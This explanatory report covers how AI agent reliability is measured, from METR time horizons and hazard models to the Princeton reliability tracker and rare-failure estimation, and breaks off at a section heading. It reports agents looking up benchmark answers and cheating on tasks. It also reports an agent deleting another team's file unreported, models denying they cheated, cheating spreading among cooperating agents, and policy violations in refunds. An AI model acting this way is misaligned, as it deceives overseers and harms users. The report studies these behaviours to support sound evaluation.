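Ordinary work seldom divides into equal steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form,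 the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80% success rate, where (t / T₅₀)ᵇ = 1/4. Both horizons are therefore predictions from a curve fitted to all the tasks.

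The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from 50%. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because the problems don't depend on one another.

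METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months.

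The exact lengths are much less certain than the growth. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. As models began to pass most of the long tasks, there were too few failures to show where the curve should fall.

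The November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour warning does not necessarily apply to the new figures. Human completion times are still a weak point. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

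Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in January that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. An expense agent that clicks through a web form may therefore fail on much shorter jobs than the headline figure suggests. The new tests also included designing new AI evaluations, which calls for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

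### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Few businesses would accept an agent that fails half the time, so they need to know how much shorter a task must be before success becomes likely. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard, meaning that an agent which has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of human working time. Success then declines as radioactive atoms decay:

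chance of success = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's together, which is why being able to do a day's work does not imply being able to do two days' work. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from the same formula:

T_q / T₅₀ = ln(q) / ln(0.5)

If an agent fails at a constant rate, it can reach 80% success only on tasks about a third (0.32) as long as its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success, the tasks must be about one seventieth (0.0145) as long as the half-life. An agent with a ten-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

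We can compare the first prediction with METR's own 80% horizons. Ord cites the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives those for GPT-5. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (constant hazard predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
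| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |

Ord considered the first ratio close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data, but the later ones are much further from it. METR (2026) announced in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even if Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by the full 20% and its 80% horizon stayed the same, its ratio would rise only to 0.09. Three models are a small sample, but the original METR paper also found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons across its models, whereas Ord's formula predicts three times.

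Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change:

chance of success = exp(−(t / λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For people, k was about 0.37. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their k showed no clear improvement.

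This persuaded Ord. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaces the constant hazard rate with a declining one, with k at about 0.6. The new model predicts more success than the old one on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, but less on shorter tasks, including those that have to be done dependably. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, the two models imply the following limits.

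| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 31 seconds |

The half-minute limit is no more certain than the nine-minute one. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well and nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, but Ord reports that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

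Hamilton's declining hazard and the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues saw in models that did not reason first come from different kinds of data, so they don't necessarily conflict. Sinha and colleagues followed the same kind of step through a single conversation, whereas METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a person. Hamilton inferred the decline by comparing short tasks with long ones. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the hazard were constant within each task. The data therefore don't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

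The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which took people 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks which took two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. A small change in the success rate can therefore move a horizon within that range by many minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time, is 25 minutes and so falls within the range. An operator who needs 99% success has little choice but to test the system on the actual job.

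### Voting at every step

Errors need not accumulate if the system removes them as they arise. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made one error per thousand moves would make about a thousand errors.

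The researchers called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for each move. Each prompt gave a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Because no call included the full history, confused text from earlier calls could not build up in the prompt. For every move, the software collected answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, then used that answer as the starting point for the next move.

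If each answer is wrong with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), a required lead of m votes gives:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵐ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of three votes, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about one in a thousand. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer jobs need few extra votes per step. In the experiment, the system completed all the moves without an error.

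The formula depends partly on the right answer being more likely than the wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers are always the same, requiring a three-vote lead before accepting an answer lowers its success rate to 23%.

Second, the errors must be independent from one vote to the next. Meyerson and colleagues found that some moves were much harder for the model than others, for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If errors were independent and all moves equally difficult, they would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire puzzle. Both votes were wrong far more often than that when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. They therefore discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, treating both as signs that the model's reasoning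 had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. For other jobs, they suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, to make shared mistakes less likely.

Voting after a long chain of steps works less well than voting on each step. Sinha and colleagues found that a majority vote on the final total barely increased the number of additions a model could handle. By the end of a long chain, most attempts may contain an error, and few of them agree on the answer. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of reliable voting rises exponentially with the number of steps in each call, which is why they voted on single moves.

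The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. Every move had one correct answer under the given strategy, so the software could compare votes exactly. The researchers could also measure the error rate before they started by checking a sample of moves against the known solution. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle, and they leave open how many important jobs can be divided into such small steps. Two good replies to a customer may share hardly any words, so a vote between them needs some way to judge whether they mean the same thing. The vote must also finish before any agent acts, or three agents could each issue the same refund.

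Agreement between repeated readings is also weaker evidence than a check against the facts. If a smudge on a hotel bill makes €189 look like €139, ten readings of the same photo may all give the wrong amount. Comparing just one reading with the traveller's card statement would reveal the error.

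## How are failure rates measured, and what have tests found?

The calculations for long jobs and large numbers of users start from a measured failure probability. Testers usually give an agent tasks with known correct results and count how often it fails. Running each task once gives only the average accuracy, which is 90% for both the patchy office assistant (always wrong on foreign invoices) and the erratic one (wrong one time in ten on everything). Testers can tell the two apart by repeating each task. Some testers also reword the instructions, simulate technical faults, or ask the agent how confident it is.

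### Repeating the same task

Let r be the chance that one run of a task succeeds. If the runs are independent, then for k runs of that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

pass^k = rᵏ

pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Testers work out each figure for every task and then average over the tasks. pass@k matters when someone can try several times and keep the best result, as a programmer with automated tests can. pass^k matters when every run has consequences, as when an agent handles the same refund request for five customers. The gap can be wide. In the benchmark runs that Lee analysed, with three attempts at each task, pass@3 was 35% and pass^3 was 12.5%.

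Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also measure outcome consistency. They calculate (2r − 1)² for each task, where r is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and average the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The two office assistants compare as follows over five runs.

| Measure | Patchy assistant | Erratic assistant |
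|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

The patchy assistant's scores do not depend on the number of runs, because a repeat always gives the same result. The erratic assistant almost always succeeds at least once in five runs, but it succeeds in all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

An agent earns full marks for consistency on a task that it always fails, so a poor agent can still score highly. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that publishes the study's results, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.80. Testers also have to estimate r from a few runs, which tends to raise the score. An agent that is equally likely to succeed or fail should score 0, but some sets of five runs will split four to one or five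 to nil by chance, so it would score 0.2 on average. Over five runs, the erratic assistant would average 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to the steps an agent takes and the resources it uses. One score compares the mix of actions in two runs, such as how many searches and file edits each contains. Another compares their order, by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. A third measures how much the time, money and computing effort vary between runs. They give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request, which would make a budget hard to plan even if both answers were right.

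### Rewording the request and breaking the tools

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded requests with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on original requests

Rabanser and colleagues cap the score at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit if rewording helps. An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the reworded ones scores 68/80, or 0.85. They use the same ratio for fault robustness, where tools time out or return errors, and for environment robustness, where a database might reorder its columns or change its date format.

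The ratio uses averages, so it can hide the changes in individual answers that Hua and colleagues found. A system with a high score may still give different answers to the same request, depending on how the customer words it.

### Asking how confident the agent is

Operators who can't check every result want to know which ones to check. Testers therefore ask an agent to state its confidence after each task, then compare that confidence with whether the task succeeded.

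Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, testers sort the results into ten bands by confidence, then find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of results in each band. If an agent states 90% confidence on the tasks in one band and gets 55% of them right, the gap is 0.35.

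Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranks above every failure.

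The Brier score combines the two:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Forecasters usually report the average squared error itself, where lower is better, but the Princeton version subtracts it from 1. The patchy assistant shows why an operator needs more than calibration. It might report its confidence in either of two ways.

| Confidence the patchy assistant states | Calibration | AUROC | Brier score |
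|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 99% on ordinary requests, 60% on foreign invoices | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

An assistant that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every result is perfectly calibrated, but an office can't use that figure to decide which results to check. Less well calibrated figures would be far more useful if all the errors had confidence below 80%, because the office could catch them by having a colleague check every result below that level.

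### Counting violations and weighing the harm

Some runs break a rule without failing the task, like the airline agent that skipped an identity check. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the record of each run and look for violations. It rated each one as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their compliance score is the share of tasks without any violation. The safety score also takes the harm into account:

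safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

If a task contains several violations, only the worst one counts. The product can hide differences that matter to an operator. An agent that commits a minor violation in 8% of tasks and one that commits a grave violation in 2% both score 0.98. The weights also treat every high-severity violation alike, whether the agent refunds the wrong customer or deletes a company's records. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm that an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

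### The Princeton tests

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The study ran each model on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The study also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

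The researchers ran every task five times, for a total of 955 ordinary runs per model. They set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it, so that any remaining variation would come from causes such as rounding on the server. The reasoning models had no such setting, so they ran with their providers' defaults. For the robustness tests, the researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, injected technical faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

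Princeton publishes scores for each agent, and the lowest and highest among the 15 were as follows.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency in cost and effort | 0.68 | 0.81 |
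| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% |

Overall reliability is the plain average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. They suggest that consistent behavior may be easier in τ-bench's customer-service tasks, which are more structured than GAIA's open-ended research tasks.

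Reliability lagged behind accuracy, but by less than it appears from the raw scores, because reliability had less room to rise. The lowest-ranked agent failed five tasks in six but still had a reliability score of 0.69. The highest-ranked agent closed 58% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, and 70% of the equivalent gap in accuracy. Most of the difference in reliability between these two agents comes from their confidence figures. The lowest-ranked agent had a Brier score of 0.43 and the highest-ranked had 0.84, while their consistency scores were 0.72 and 0.82 and their robustness scores were 0.92 and 0.94.

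Consistency improved little with newer models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but take them in a different order. Temperature settings may explain part of the slow progress, because older models ran without random sampling, while the reasoning models, which are mostly newer, kept their providers' sampling settings.

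Most agents handled technical faults and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, and its effect varied more between models. This surprised the researchers, since a failed tool sounds like a bigger problem than a rephrased request. The difference may arise because an agent gets an error message when a tool times out and can try again, but nothing alerts it when it misreads an instruction.

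Calibration improved markedly in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than earlier ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeded 80% of the time, had an AUROC of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where higher is better. It would have scored about 0.84 if it had stated 80% confidence on every task. Its confidence figures would therefore be of little use for choosing which results to check.

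On the customer-service tasks, the researchers checked four rules: the agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge or refund the correct amount, must verify the customer's identity, and must not let a customer persuade it to depart from the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But for nine of the 15 agents, the tracker's scores imply an average severity above 0.5, which low and medium violations alone could not produce, so at least some of those agents' violations were severe.

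### Errors in the tests themselves

A failure rate is only as good as the test behind it, and the Princeton researchers had to correct several mistakes, some their own and some in the benchmarks. One was in the formula for outcome consistency, which Princeton originally gave as:

1 − (sample variance of the results) / (r × (1 − r))

The formula was meant to compare the variation between runs with the largest variation possible. But for pass-or-fail results, the sample variance always equals r × (1 − r) × K/(K − 1), where r is the success rate and K is the number of runs. With five runs, the ratio was therefore 1.25 for every task with mixed results. The formula then gave −0.25, which the software raised to 0, so a task with four successes out of five scored the same as one with three.

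Four readers independently reported the error. The corrected formula divides the observed variance by 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have, and subtracts the result from 1. This simplifies to (2r − 1)², where r is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The old formula in effect measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed, which is meaningful but much stricter than the researchers had intended.

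They also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA. The software gave the agent only part of each task's file, but the agent could open the folder containing the whole file, which included the correct answer. The names of other folders revealed which benchmark the agent was taking. In many cases, the agent went straight to a website with a copy of the answers. Princeton removed the answers from the files, disguised the folder names and blocked the common websites that host copies. The same review found faults that made agents look worse than they were. For instance, a missing software component made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail.

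The airline tasks had a different problem. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, in 24 of the original 50, so the study used only the other 26. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full and corrected sets. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably. It also improved calibration, because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

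### Objections to the reliability scores

As models approach perfect accuracy, separate reliability scores may become unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues reply that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents are likely to stay well short of perfect scores. But the objection is stronger than they allow, because an agent with an average accuracy of a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy the minimum is 0.36, which leaves room for agents to differ, but at 99% it is 0.96. Outcome consistency therefore depends partly on accuracy, although the study describes its measures as independent of it.

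Highly accurate agents can have similar outcome consistency scores even when the difference between them still matters. Suppose one assistant fails at random on 1% of requests, and another always fails on one kind of request in a hundred and never on the others. Their scores would be 0.96 and 1. If each handled the same kind of request a hundred times, the first would have a 37% chance of making no errors, while the second would make none on 99 out of 100 kinds of request. For highly accurate agents, pass^k with a large k is therefore more informative than outcome consistency.

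Critics can also object that weighting consistency, robustness and predictability equally is arbitrary. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective and advise operators to look at the individual scores that matter for their work. For example, the agent with the highest overall reliability on the tracker ranks only tenth of 15 for prompt robustness, so a business whose customers type their own requests might prefer another.

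The narrow range of tasks is a more serious limitation. Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do. There were only 26 customer-service tasks, so a single task moves the average by almost four percentage points. The researchers also used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and other software might produce different scores. They plan to test widely used coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Their results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge but do not establish a failure rate for any other job.

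The results also don't cover the newest models. In late November 2026, the most recent models the tracker listed were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It is unclear whether reliability still lags in models released since then.

### Disagreement between runs as a warning

Repeated runs can also help after testing, because an operator can compare the results without knowing the correct answer. Suppose the office has each assistant do every job twice and sends the job to a person when the results differ. With the erratic assistant, both runs are right 81% of the time, one is right 18% of the time, and both are wrong 1% of the time. Even if two wrong results always matched, a person would check 18 jobs in a hundred, and only about 1.2% of the remaining results would be wrong, compared with 10% for a single run. With the patchy assistant, the two runs would always agree, so the office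 would pay for a second run that caught no errors.

Consistent tool choices went with correct results in Yagubyan's tests of office agents, which is some evidence that the method works in practice, although part of the link comes from how Yagubyan scored success. Yagubyan used ten runs at a temperature of 1, while the Princeton tests used five runs at a temperature of zero. Tests at a temperature of 1 show more of the variation that users are likely to meet, and tests at zero show how much variation remains without sampling.

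Comparing repeated runs of an agent would miss many failures on hard tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that most of the tasks the agent failed at least once were tasks it failed every time. A comparison would catch such a failure only if the agent went wrong differently each time. An operator could compare different models instead, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that models often learn from the same data and may make the same mistakes.

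Comparing runs may still be a better guide than the agent's own confidence, given that confidence had AUROC scores of 0.54 to 0.75 on the tracker. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent's observable behavior, such as unusually varied actions or a sudden change in how often it uses its tools, might predict failures more dependably than its own reports, but they leave this as a question for future research.

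### How often do current models cheat?

The Princeton tests mostly measure honest mistakes, but an agent can also reach its goal in a way its user would never have approved. Researchers call this reward hacking when the agent meets the literal terms of a test or instruction but defeats its purpose, for example by altering the program that scores its work. The agents that looked up GAIA's answers did something similar.

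The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models, several much newer than those in the Princeton study. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, the user asked an agent to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

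| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences in score are unlikely to be due to chance, but the small ones could be. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scores are also averages over the scenarios, so they don't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario.

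Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, so the scenarios are not a random sample of the work people give to agents. Everyday jobs may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. A score of 0.8% therefore does not mean that a business should expect eight cases of cheating in every thousand jobs. The benchmark also does not count plain errors. An agent that misreads €189 as €139 on a hotel bill has not cheated, so a model could have an excellent score and still make costly mistakes.

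The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble a particular job. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests in 2026 were less reassuring. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. This is consistent with the low rates in the newer benchmark, because a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 91% chance of cheating at least once in 300. The number of models that ever cheat therefore depends heavily on how many runs the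 testers make. The models and tasks were also different. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) likewise found that every leading model exploited loopholes in a set of eight test settings, which included work other than programming. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least.

Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and language models can be unreliable at spotting it. The benchmark's tasks instead contain deliberate loopholes, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more dependable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others that the designers did not think of.

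A rate measured on single agents may also be far too low for agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Catching the cheat gave only partial protection, as 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread this way are not independent, so an operator cannot predict them by multiplying a single agent's rate by the team's size.

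## How can failures too rare to show up in testing be estimated?

Suppose an airline tests its assistant on 300 customer requests and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, and the airline can calculate how high it might be. Testers can use more elaborate methods to estimate rates too low to measure by counting failures, but each method relies on its own assumptions.

### What a clean test shows

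If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n runs succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the failure probability at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, and treat it as an upper limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers use it for side effects, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small trials in which no patient has the adverse event.

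| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The airline's 300 clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, since a perfect assistant would also have passed. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 4.7 million runs with one failure, instead of three million with none.

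Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at what a clean test implies about the future. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for a thousand hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another thousand. Counting runs instead of hours, the chance that the next m runs all succeed after n clean ones is:

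n / (n + m)

After 300 runs without a failure, the chance of another 300 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 3,000 without one is 9%. At 20,000 conversations a day, the airline's assistant handles 300 in about 22 minutes.

Whether a test finds failures also depends on how hard the testers look for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers checked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Similarly, a tester who reads only an assistant's replies will not notice that it refunded €139 instead of €189.

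### Many runs of a few prompts

The rule of three assumes that every run uses a new request drawn at random from those customers will send. Sending ten requests 30 times each would also give 300 runs, but they would be much weaker evidence.

The patchy office assistant always fails on a tenth of requests. If the office picks ten requests at random and runs each 30 times, the assistant has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing all 300 runs. If the office instead picks 300 requests at random and runs each once, the chance of a clean test is less than one in a trillion. Ten prompts therefore count as only ten trials for estimating the share of requests that an assistant always gets wrong, however often the tester repeats them, and a clean test puts the upper limit on that share at 26%.

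The same problem affects a test that does find failures. With m prompts and k runs of each, the uncertainty in the measured failure rate is:

variance = B/m + W/(m × k)

B is the variance in failure probability between prompts, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Running the same prompts more times shrinks only the second term. So for a fixed number of runs, a tester gets the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate by running as many different prompts as possible, once each.

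However, running each prompt once is a poor way to find out which prompts can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts through two small models five times each, then 150 times each in a separate test. The prompts came from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and an answer counted as a failure if it gave harmful guidance or did not properly decline a harmful task. The same statistics apply to a mistaken refund, though it is a different kind of failure.

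| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The extra runs barely changed the overall failure rate, but they doubled the number of Qwen prompts observed to fail and more than tripled the number for Gemma. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of failing at least once in five runs, but a 78% chance in 150. The overall rate stayed about the same because the five-run test covered many such prompts and had already caught a fair sample of their failures.

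### Choosing which prompts to test further

Running every prompt 150 times took more than 850,000 runs for each model. Broadwater and Broadwater wanted to know whether testers could find most of the hidden failures with fewer runs. They took the prompts that had passed all five runs (4,923 for Qwen) and tried to predict which would fail later.

They first turned each prompt into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, and added 35 simple measurements such as length and readability. They then trained a program on the results of the five-run test to score each prompt's risk of failure. To keep the test fair, they scored each prompt with a version of the program that had not been trained on that prompt or others with the same intent.

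Of the Qwen prompts that had passed the first test, 16.0% failed at least once in the 150-run test. Among the tenth with the highest scores, 40.8% failed at least once. Testing only that tenth would have found 25.4% of the hidden failures on Qwen and 18.7% on Gemma, compared with 10% for a random tenth. Testing the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed is a much simpler method, and it did nearly as well on Qwen. Picking the longest prompts helped on Gemma but did worse than chance on Qwen.

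This helps a team decide where to look next, but three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top-scoring tenth of prompts, so a prompt with a low score can still fail. Broadwater and Broadwater warn against treating the failure rate among the selected prompts as the rate for all prompts, because the team picked ones that seemed likely to fail. The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark and two small models.

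### Sampling from a version of the model that fails more often

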